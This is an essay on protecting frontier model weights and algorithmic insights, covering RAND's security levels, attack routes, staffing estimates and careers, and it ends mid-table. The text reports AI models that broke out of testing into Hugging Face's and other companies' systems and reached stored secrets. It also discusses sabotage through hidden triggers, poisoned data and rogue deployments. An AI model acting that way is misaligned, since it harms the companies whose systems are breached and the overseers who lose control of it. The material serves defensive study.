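# Cybersecurity work at frontier AI companies, and how its value depends on closeness to frontier development

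## What frontier AI companies must protect, and from whom

Cybersecurity at frontier AI companies protects the most capable AI systems, and the knowledge used to build them, from theft and sabotage. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Much of their security work is the same as at any large firm. Staff patch software, control who can log in to which systems, watch for intruders and check suppliers. The stakes are more unusual, because a foreign intelligence agency may find a single file worth a sustained effort to steal, and a stolen copy could be used to harm people who have never dealt with the company.

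People who discuss careers in this field often claim that security work does more good the closer it is to frontier development. Whether this is true depends on what attackers could steal or sabotage, who would try, and which workers could stop them.

### The assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, focuses on weights largely because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a trained model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thief avoids paying for the data, research and computing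 that went into training, and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

A stolen copy also escapes its developer's control. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts only on servers it runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that many safeguards reside in the weights themselves, which puts those within a thief's reach too. A theft by a rival power, on the same account, could wipe out years of technological lead and sharpen the race between countries. Nobody can recall a copy once it is out. (When a developer publishes its weights by choice, guarding its own copies against theft no longer serves any purpose.)

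The large size of frontier model weights, which run to terabytes, helps developers protect them. Most staff need to use the model but not to read the weight file, so a developer can keep the file on a few machines, behind an interface that returns the model's answers but not its weights. It can also cap how fast data may leave those machines. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, which gives the developer a chance to notice. The experts RAND interviewed strongly disagreed about such caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

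Know-how lacks this bulk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, covers "algorithmic insights", its term for new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems markedly better or cheaper to build and run. These insights matter a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year.

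The study finds insights harder to protect than weights for several reasons. An insight is spread across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories, so securing any one of these does not protect it. Many engineers need it to do their jobs, and outsiders can sometimes infer it from how a product behaves. A valuable insight can also be compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, which limits on outgoing data cannot prevent. One example is the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models rest. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, under which each person learns only the part of the work they need, but this reduces the free exchange of ideas on which research depends.

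Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight gives them a better way of making models. The insight can be useful for several generations of models, but only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. The paper gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that obtained this method before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

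Sabotage, unlike theft, changes the model itself. An attacker who can alter the training data, the training code or the finished weights might plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it, and the flaw would then reach every user of the model. This threat to the integrity of training has received less attention in the literature than theft. RAND acknowledged the importance of integrity in 2024 but left it out of its study, along with the poisoning of training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss it mainly where sabotage serves theft, as when poisoned data teaches a model to collect its developer's secrets and release them when triggered. Some defences work against both threats, since a thief and a saboteur may need access to the same systems. But a developer could keep its weights perfectly secret and still train on corrupted data, so a high grade for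 weight security is little evidence that training is safe from sabotage.

Developers now also have to guard knowledge of weaknesses in cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. By the first half of 2027, they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

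That secrecy was a choice made for this case. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two new attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. Like an algorithmic insight, such a finding may be short enough to memorize, but its theft would harm people outside the company. It should become less useful to attackers as the rest of the world switches standards, so it needs strong protection for a few years and perhaps not much longer. Rivals may also find the same weaknesses themselves, as the companies concede when they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Guarding the notes would not be enough anyway, because a model that found a weakness once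 can presumably find it again. That gives a thief another reason to want the weights, and the two companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

### The attackers

Most attempted attacks on any company come from people with modest skills and no particular interest in it. Professional criminals are more capable, and they will work on a target for weeks or months to make money. The intelligence services of states are more capable still, because they are more patient and have already paid for more tools. A state that holds a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, can use it against one more target at little extra cost. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that *The Washington Post* reported in 2013 and that RAND cites.

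Insiders don't fit this ranking of attackers by resources, because their advantage is access. A disgruntled researcher may know little about hacking but have a legitimate login to important systems. An outsider who steals or buys that login is hard to distinguish from the researcher. RAND's interviewees disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Two years later, participants in the study of algorithmic insights ranked human sources as their top concern, including employees who reveal information unintentionally.

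In 2026, AI companies' own models joined the list of attackers. CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) reported that in July, some of OpenAI's most advanced models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them. According to a fuller account in August, reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta also reported that its most advanced coding model had entered another company's systems and made changes there, according to *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* (Mehammer, 2026). For a security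 team, such a model combines an insider's position with the skills of a capable outsider, and it can work at any hour. It has no obvious place in schemes that sort attackers by salary, headcount and motive.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND built its 2024 report on interviews with 32 experts, among them government security officials and senior staff of frontier developers, and on evidence from real attacks. It lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Attackers can:

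- run unauthorised code, for instance through a zero-day or through an old flaw that the victim never patched;
- steal or guess credentials;
- undermine the system that controls access;
- go around that system, perhaps to a forgotten and less secure copy of the weights;
- exploit features peculiar to AI, including distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs so as to copy some of its abilities;
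- reach guarded data or networks by unusual means such as wiretaps or stray electronic emissions;
- get physical access, by anything from a planted device to a military takeover;
- come in through suppliers;
- use people, through bribes, extortion or a spy who applies for a job.

Few of these are exotic. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years. RAND stresses that because the list is so long, effort spent on one category does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security, for example, does not help against a bribed administrator.

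The experts then scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5, based on how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation against an average technology company. Eight vectors scored 1 for all attackers below the level of a state and higher for states. RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level at which some attacker could feasibly use the vector it blocks. The resulting scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table defines each level and lists the attackers' resources as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

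| Level | Definition of a system at this level | Resources of the attacker | Example of an attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying out well-known tricks |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", of moderate effort or without a chosen target | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A lone professional hacker looking for any company with a weak spot |
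| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | A disgruntled employee who tries to copy the weights |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation, of which the top states can run over 100 a year |
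| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the highest-priority operations of "the top cyber-capable institutions" | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading state that has made these weights one of its handful of top targets |

SL4 is defined as likely to stop the attacks it covers, but SL5 only as plausibly able to. The measures also become far more intrusive at higher levels. SL2 mostly requires ordinary good practice, such as keeping weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL4 the developer stops trusting software alone at critical points and enforces limits in hardware. At SL5 it also stores weights on a network with no outside connection except where production use requires one. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach because some of the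 necessary equipment did not exist, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND offers the scale's lists of measures as a rough calibration, not as a standard to certify against. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were far apart on the upper levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, others that nothing would ever seriously hinder a top state. Repeated attacks also make a defence less reliable over time. If it stops nine attempts in ten and an adversary makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. "Likely" protection against one operation can therefore mean rather poor protection over a year, at least against an attacker who has the resources to keep trying.

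### The public record on theft

In 2024, RAND counted at least one, and perhaps two, irretrievable leaks of a leading model. It cites a Meta language model that spread online in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

A more recent case involves Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers but is not a frontier developer. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), financially motivated criminals broke into its systems twice in October 2026, the second time through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's 9 November notice listed a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data accessed. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen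 Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data. Access does not prove that anyone took a usable copy, and a customer's unfinished model is much less valuable to steal than a frontier one. Still, the case shows that ordinary criminals, with no reported state backing, can reach a company's model weights through a supplier. No frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its own weights by early December 2026.

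The lack of public reports of stolen frontier weights is weak evidence of safety, because several thefts could have happened without becoming public. Most intrusions by skilled and persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. Copying weights doesn't disrupt the developer's own model, so a theft can go unnoticed. Victims may also have commercial or diplomatic reasons not to disclose a theft.

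### Five distances from the frontier

Proximity here means how directly a worker can change the protections around frontier models, regardless of employer. An accountant at Anthropic has little proximity, while an engineer at a cloud company that stores Anthropic's weights may have a lot. Most jobs a security professional might consider fall into five levels of proximity.

1. A developer's own security staff. They can reduce the number of people with access to the weights, build the interface that keeps the file from leaving, and investigate an alarm at three in the morning. They can also argue with management about the cost of all this.
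2. Suppliers and testers with access. These include cloud providers, companies that host models, and third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models, often before release and with some safeguards off. They control their own part of the route to the model. RAND's SL3 accordingly expects security across the supply chain to match the developer's own.
3. Researchers, standards writers and officials. They change nothing on a developer's servers themselves. They design protections that do not yet exist, write down what good security consists of, or set rules and deadlines, and their work takes effect when a developer adopts it.
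4. Security staff at companies that use AI. They protect their employer's data and its paid access to models. Criminals now steal such access and resell it, and Greig cites investigators at Google who saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. When the software company Notion learned of the Fireworks breaches, it disconnected its systems and deleted the data it held there. That protected Notion's customers and left the security of frontier weights as it was.
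5. Defenders of common software and infrastructure. They look after code that everyone uses, and after hospitals, water plants and power grids. More than 100 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, warned in August 2026 that such organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported.

The list is ordered only by directness, and the people at the bottom sometimes affect a frontier developer more than their position suggests. OpenSSL, free software that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, had 21 recorded high-severity flaws in the nine years before RAND's report. A volunteer who finds the next one may never have thought about frontier developers or hospitals, but still closes a possible way into a frontier developer's network and those of many hospitals.

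## The argument for working close to the frontier, and its critics

The case for sending security professionals to work near frontier models comes mostly from a small group of people who fund efforts to prevent global catastrophes or give career advice on them. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy proposed information security as a career for people who want to reduce the risk of such catastrophes. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours thinks AI security may be the most useful career open to someone with security experience, according to *AI security*, its current review of the field. In 2026, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimated how many people work on the field's main problems and called for more people to work on five neglected ones.

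These three sources are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. Two come from the same grantmaker. Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with staff at 80,000 Hours, which thanks Chaver in the acknowledgements of its review.

None of them lays the argument out step by step, but between them they supply most of these premises:

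1. A few frontier models account for most of the harm that a security failure could cause.
2. A thief who takes the weights escapes the developer's safeguards.
3. Nobody can recall a stolen copy.
4. AI now speeds up AI research, so a stolen model is worth more to a thief than it used to be.
5. Few people work on the problem, so one more can make a noticeable difference.

### How well the premises hold up

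80,000 Hours makes the boldest claim, that most of the worst outcomes from AI are "downstream of security failures". It gives four examples: a rogue state steals weights and uses them for cyberattacks, terrorists trick a model into helping them design a virus, an AI subverts the systems meant to monitor it, and a major power trains a model in secret and sets off an arms race. Only the first involves stealing weights. The others call for different work, some of it in data centres or government offices, so the claim is a better argument for AI security as a field than for guarding any one company's files.

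Zabel and Muehlhauser, whose worry was narrower, expected states and others to attack the leading AI projects and feared two consequences if the attacks succeeded. A malicious or careless group might steal the technology and become the first to deploy an AI powerful enough to transform society. Theft could also intensify races between developers, who might then release systems before anyone had checked them properly. Both consequences concern who leads the field, so the argument applies only to models more advanced than those the thief already has.

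The first premise therefore holds only for a limited time. Other models will soon match today's leading model, and a thief will then gain little by stealing it. In the meantime, even perfect protection of the weights would not stop others from copying its abilities through distillation. In a joint advisory on this practice from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI report that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. They say such copying makes development much faster and cheaper.

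The premises about lost safeguards and unrecallable copies are the firmest, because both follow from what weights are. One possible exception is controls built into chips, which are on Chaver's list of useful projects and might stop a thief from running a stolen model at scale. Serving a frontier model to many users takes a lot of hardware, so such controls could limit the damage after a theft if the thief could not find enough chips that lack them.

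The premise about AI-assisted research is newer. 80,000 Hours mentions AI that builds AI mainly as a danger from misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, and does not apply the point to theft. The best evidence for the premise comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the question, examining performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

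The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and a lower figure of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Both also report that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further.

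If the finding is right, someone who steals such a model gets a research tool as well as a product. Anthropic evidently thinks that even a description of its progress is valuable. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has commercial reasons to say this, so the redactions are only modest evidence that the information would help rivals. Still, if a few paragraphs about the research could help a rival, a model that does part of the research would presumably help much more.

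Faster progress also makes stolen weights outdated sooner. If a developer now takes six months to produce a clearly better model instead of a year, a thief who merely runs the stolen copy has half as long at the frontier. The exception is a thief with enough computers and engineers to use the copy for new research, which in practice means a well-equipped state or a rival developer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) On such a path, a theft that closed a six-month gap might decide who reached superintelligence first. So the fourth premise raises the stakes mainly for attacks by the strongest adversaries, which are also the hardest to stop.

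### How many people do the work

The scarcity premise is the oldest. Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded in February 2018, and still hadn't found one when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote their post. Senior people in the profession told them that talented candidates could choose among prestigious jobs paying six or seven figures. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that current demand was for 3 to 15 security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risk. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75.

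Chaver's investigation comes closest to a later census. It divides security work for very powerful AI into three groups: securing AI and computing from malicious people, securing systems from AI that acts against its developers' wishes, and responding to AI's hacking abilities. Chaver listed the organisations active on each problem and estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. From this, Chaver shortlisted five problems that seemed important and understaffed. The table splits the first problem in two because Chaver estimated its parts separately.

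| Shortlisted problem | Examples of the work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Model security: keeping weights and algorithms confidential | Building SL5 protections; drafting rules that demand high security | 30–40 |
| Model security: keeping models free of sabotage | Filtering training data and tracing its origin; working out how a saboteur might strike during development | 30–50 |
| Authorisation against misuse | Checking who customers are; licensing; controls on chips | 2–10 |
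| Secure verification of computing | Proving what a data centre is training or running, in a way that resists tampering | 20–30 |
| Safe use of AI workers that nobody fully trusts | Giving AI workers identities and narrow permissions; monitoring them inside a developer | 5–15 |
| Rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without authorisation | Watching network boundaries and computer use; preparing a response | 1–5 |

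Chaver puts the total at about 120 people. Most of them also do other work, so the effort amounts to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time jobs. For comparison, roughly 200 people work on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Critical infrastructure has 150 to 200 people, and so does "epistemic security", which includes watermarks for AI-made content and proof of where digital evidence came from. Another 120 to 150 work on securing code written by AI, and 70 to 80 on testing how well models can hack. Chaver considers several of these areas important but thinks they already have a fair amount of money, talent and attention. A low headcount alone was not enough to put an area on the shortlist, since Chaver left off tracking real AI-enabled attacks, which only 5 to 10 people work on.

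Chaver calls the investigation behind these figures "relatively shallow", stresses that it is not Coefficient Giving's official position, and says it probably missed independent and unpublished research. Much of what a developer's security team does is unpublished, so the count is likely to be least complete for these teams, whose work is especially valuable if the proximity argument is right. Chaver also set out to count only people who had significantly advanced these problems with existential risk in view. An engineer who patches servers at Google DeepMind may make a theft less likely and still not be counted. About five million people work in cybersecurity worldwide, and frontier developers can hire from among them. The figure of 120 therefore describes a small research community, and the number of people who protect frontier models day to day must be larger.

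Going by the midpoints of the table's ranges, about 75 of the 120 people have worked on theft and sabotage, the threats that people usually mention when they recommend jobs at developers. About 45 have worked on the other four problems. The fewest people have worked on rogue deployments, though that estimate may now be too low, since an event like the Hugging Face break-in tends to attract staff. That work also requires closeness, because someone has to monitor the developer's own network. But verification has to satisfy outsiders such as foreign governments, so a developer's employees cannot do all of it.

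Chaver calls security work at a frontier developer "the most direct way to work on these problems", but adds that it concentrates on urgent, short-term implementation and gives less attention to protections that developers will need in a few years. Chaver also describes a three-stage path from research to adoption. A policy research organisation defines a goal and sketches solutions, a technical organisation makes them usable, and then sales, industry standards or regulation get developers to adopt them. RAND's 2024 report followed part of this path, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to it in their safety policies. A proposal for chips that can prove their location also followed part of it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, promoted the idea first. It later appeared in the Trump administration's AI plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

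According to Chaver, the gap is in the middle of this path. Outside the developers, many proposals have no organisation building them, and few technical standards are ready for legislators to adopt. Chaver suggests filling the gap with non-profit research organisations that publish their technology, consultancies that build prototypes to order, and start-ups that sell security products. A start-up has to sell what customers want now, which may be far from what would stop a leading state. Six years after his post with Zabel, Muehlhauser made a similar complaint about AI safety in general. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025), he said that perhaps most helpful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications.

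### From the premises to a choice of job

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that more people should protect frontier models. They leave open whether the person closest to the servers does the most to protect them. A simple formula separates the considerations:

**value = loss at stake × cut in its probability × share that would not happen otherwise**

The loss at stake is the harm the bad event would cause, measured in any unit as long as every job uses the same one. The cut in probability is how much less likely the worker's efforts make that event. The last factor, the counterfactual share, is the portion of that cut that would be missing if the worker had turned the job down and the employer had hired the next candidate, or nobody.

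The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of anything.

| Job | Loss at stake | Cut in probability | Share that would not happen otherwise | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer at one frontier developer | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Author of a standard that four developers adopt | 4 × 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Security engineer at an ordinary company | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

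The engineer has five times as much effect on their developer's security as the standards author has on any one of the four developers. The standards job is still worth more, because it reaches more developers and few other people would have done it. For the engineer, 1,000 × 0.001 is 1, so the job's value equals the last factor, which reflects how hard the engineer is to replace. If that factor is above 0.64, the engineering job is worth more. The engineering job is therefore the better choice for someone the developer could hardly replace, and the standards job is better for someone who narrowly beat the runner-up.

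The standards job's weakness is that its value depends on developers adopting the standard. Each developer that adopts it adds 0.16, so with one adopter the job is worth about half as much as the engineering job, and with two it is worth slightly more. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that the four developers adopt the standard at all, the expected value falls to about 0.26, below the engineer's 0.3.

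The job at the ordinary company comes last, although the person in it cuts the probability of a breach by fifty times as much as the engineer at the frontier developer does. In its simplest form, the proximity argument is that the stakes are so much larger near the frontier that a tiny effect there outweighs a big one elsewhere. But the result depends on the assumption that the frontier engineer cuts the probability of a breach by one in 1,000, and nobody knows how to measure that effect. If it were actually one in 12,000, the two jobs would tie.

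The formula also treats the four developers' losses as separate, but they may not be. If all four have comparable models, a thief needs only one and will probably try the least secure developer. An engineer who improves security at the best-defended developer may then do little except send the thief to another, while a standard that raises security at the least secure one could be worth more than its average effect suggests. If one developer is far ahead, its model is the main target, and the case for working there is stronger.

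Zabel and Muehlhauser's recommendation depended on the last factor. They thought a member of a leading project's security team could do a lot of good if that person was better than the likely replacement or understood the safety problem better. Small organisations struggled to find even one candidate in 2019, but the big developers seem to have an easier time in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. A former intelligence officer who applies to such a team may well be competing against people with similar records, and would then add less than the job's importance suggests.

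Some applicants are harder to replace than their skills alone would suggest, because these jobs also require trust. Before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. A developer worried about spies cannot simply hire the next most skilled applicant, and people whose histories are easy to check, or who already hold a security clearance, are scarcer than qualified engineers in general. 80,000 Hours also reports that few people, even inside frontier developers, combine security skills with expertise in AI.

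A developer would lose money if a rival stole its model, so it will pay for a good deal of security without encouragement. It has less reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the rest of the world. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* applies this point to SL5, which it says could take five years of research and massive investment. Strong protection also slows a company's other work. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official cited in Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says that better security would require developers to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict what staff can access, which could delay improvements to their models. A security worker adds little by doing what the company would have paid for anyway, and more by getting it to accept protections it would otherwise have postponed,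 though this takes influence as well as skill.

### The comparison with other industries

Some critics think the proximity argument wrongly assumes that a dangerous product's safety is decided entirely where it is made. In other industries, organizations that use or maintain such products also help manage the risks. Since 2013, international aviation rules have called for formal safety management at airlines and maintenance firms. In 2011, after the financial crisis, American regulators told banks to manage the risks of the mathematical models they use, including models bought from vendors. Hospitals report side effects that a drug's inventor could not have seen in trials. Cloud companies secure their own infrastructure, while customers are responsible for what they put on it.

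Safety research provides a theory behind this pattern. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, treats safety as a property of a whole system in operation, so safety work cannot be finished before the product is in use. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in the 1990s that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards unsafe practice without deciding to, so someone on the spot has to notice the change. The risks of an AI model with access to a bank's payment system, for example, depend on the permissions the bank gave it, which the developer may know nothing about. On this view, if security specialists concentrate at a few developers, thousands of other organisations have nobody who understands what they have installed.

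This argument works well for accidents and misuse at companies that use AI, but much less well for theft. An airline's safety department can do nothing about a burglary at Boeing's design office, and a bank's AI specialist has no control over weights copied from a developer. The thief runs the model on other computers, where customers' safeguards don't apply. Nuclear power may be a closer comparison, because every plant operator manages the risk of accidents, while governments require special protection for weapons-usable material at the relatively few sites that hold it. Frontier weights resemble that material in one respect, since their theft could harm people who never dealt with the site that held them.

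Sabotage falls somewhere in between. Preventing it is the developer's job, but a planted behaviour may appear only when the model is in use, and a customer who monitors the model closely might see it first.

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the comparison with aviation and banking is about where a whole profession should work, while the formula is about where one more person should. Society could need 99 per cent of its security staff in ordinary organisations, and the next person to choose could still do more good near a frontier model, because so few of the five million already work there. This would change as the developers' teams filled up.

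A subtler version of the objection is that funded jobs are in short supply, not willing people. Well-known training programmes in AI safety turn away the great majority of their applicants. If the job market is similar, one more applicant to a frontier developer changes only who gets the job, while a person who persuades a hospital group to create a security post for AI increases the amount of security work done. However, most of those applicants are probably not experienced security engineers. 80,000 Hours describes a field with far more junior than senior people, where demand is strongest for specialists in infrastructure, hardware and verification. The objection is therefore persuasive for a recent graduate but much weaker for someone who has spent ten years defending a large cloud network.

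### Whether security is futile

Chaver lists four arguments against the whole field, calls them all reasonable, and does not try to rebut them one by one. The most sweeping is that a superintelligent AI could evade any protection people devise, so people should work only on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Even if the premise is true, the period before such an AI exists matters. The models that escaped their tests in July 2026 were skilled hackers, but they were not superintelligent. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think that people can test today's language models and largely control the risks with established security practice and policy. They were responding to pessimism about current AI agents, and their view offers little reassurance about a much stronger system that could find flaws no human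 had thought of.

Alignment does not solve the separate problem of human thieves. Even if a developer trains a powerful model that wants only what it should, a thief with the weights can train it further towards other goals. Alignment work therefore needs security to protect its results, but security cannot replace it, since the defences around a hostile superintelligence may eventually fail. Chaver adds that the shortlist matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. People would then have to get useful work out of systems they could not trust, and even a temporary barrier would give researchers more time.

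The futility objection does have force on timing. In the formula, the cut in probability shrinks as attackers improve, whether they are AI systems or people with AI's help. If Cotra's naive extrapolation came true, someone who retrained for two years would arrive too late to help. That favours people who can start now, as 80,000 Hours also recommends, and projects that take months rather than a decade.

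A related objection is that security is intractable for more ordinary reasons, such as its cost or how easily a persuasive person or AI can manipulate an employee. Some of RAND's experts thought so, at least about defences against a top state. But a defence that fails against the best attackers can still stop less capable ones, who are far more numerous. Companies can also partly guard against human weakness, for example by requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights, so that an attacker has to deceive or bribe both. Chaver also points to existing techniques and well-defined problems as an advantage over more speculative safety research, because a security engineer can usually tell whether a particular vulnerability has been fixed.

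Chaver's remaining objection about priorities is that other fields may be even smaller and at least as important. The headcounts cover only security, so they can't be used to test this. But the same reasoning applies within the shortlist, where a newcomer would join at most about ten people in authorisation or rogue deployments, compared with several dozen in theft or sabotage.

### Whether security concentrates power

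Security that works could still have bad results, and Chaver raises two possibilities. If nobody can steal from the leading developer, that company, or the government that controls it, may be the only one with the most powerful AI for longer, and could use it to dominate everyone else. A rival state that can neither match the technology nor steal it might also attack before the gap grows too wide. These objections are more serious than the claim that security work is futile, because they imply that the work could do more harm than good.

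However, theft is a poor remedy for concentrated power. It gives the model to the most capable thief, usually the intelligence service of a large state, and leaves the public and smaller countries no better off. Two secretive holders may restrain each other, or they may race. Zabel and Muehlhauser feared a race in 2019, and events since then have not made that fear look unreasonable.

80,000 Hours accepts that a secure and well-aligned AI could still help whoever controls it to seize power, or become the object of an arms race. It proposes verification as a response. If inspectors could confirm how much computing a developer uses and what it is training, governments could agree on limits and check that others kept to them. The measuring equipment would need strong security, because a signatory that could tamper with it could cheat. Chaver's estimate of 20 to 30 contributors suggests that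 work on verification is well behind what the problem requires. The technology would also help only if governments wanted an agreement, which nobody can count on.

The kind of security work therefore matters as much as where it is done. Measures that only keep outsiders away from the weights strengthen the position of whoever runs the company, while measures against sabotage can also restrain insiders. 80,000 Hours warns of "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to serve one person or group, which someone might plant in a model before attempting to seize power. A rule that no single person can change the training data or code unobserved would hinder a foreign agent, and also a chief executive who could not switch it off. An engineer inside the company can implement this rule, but making sure that the executive cannot switch it off probably requires someone outside.

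People who worry about a race between AI developers also object that joining a frontier developer in any role may help it move faster. This objection is more about the choice of employer than the value of security, and it applies far more to an engineer employed by the developer than to someone who writes standards or builds verification equipment for an independent institute.

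## How well model weights are protected in late 2026

The protections developers already have in place determine how much a security worker can still reduce the risk of theft. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it has published a list of its main controls and said which attackers it does not expect those controls to stop.

### The ten controls

Anthropic calls its protections for weights ASL-3 security, after the third of its AI Safety Levels. It activated them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, before it had established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls, planned around six kinds of attack: taking over an employee's device, tampering with software or services that Anthropic relies on, breaking into an office or coercing staff, attacking cloud systems, gaining wider access once inside, and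 getting the data out.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) highlights ten controls. A second edition in August listed the same ten, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that edition's security content. The table's last column lists the specialists who usually do this work at large technology companies.

| Control | What it makes harder | Usual specialist |
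|---|---|---|
| Approved-software list | Running malware on a staff computer, however it got there | Endpoint engineer, who secures laptops and phones |
| Hardware keys for logging in | Stealing credentials through a fake login page | Identity engineer, who manages accounts and permissions |
| Device authorisation | Logging in from a computer Anthropic does not manage | Identity and endpoint engineers |
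| Two-person approval | Reaching the weights through one compromised or dishonest employee | Identity engineer |
| Hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts | Using a stolen login for long | Cloud security engineer |
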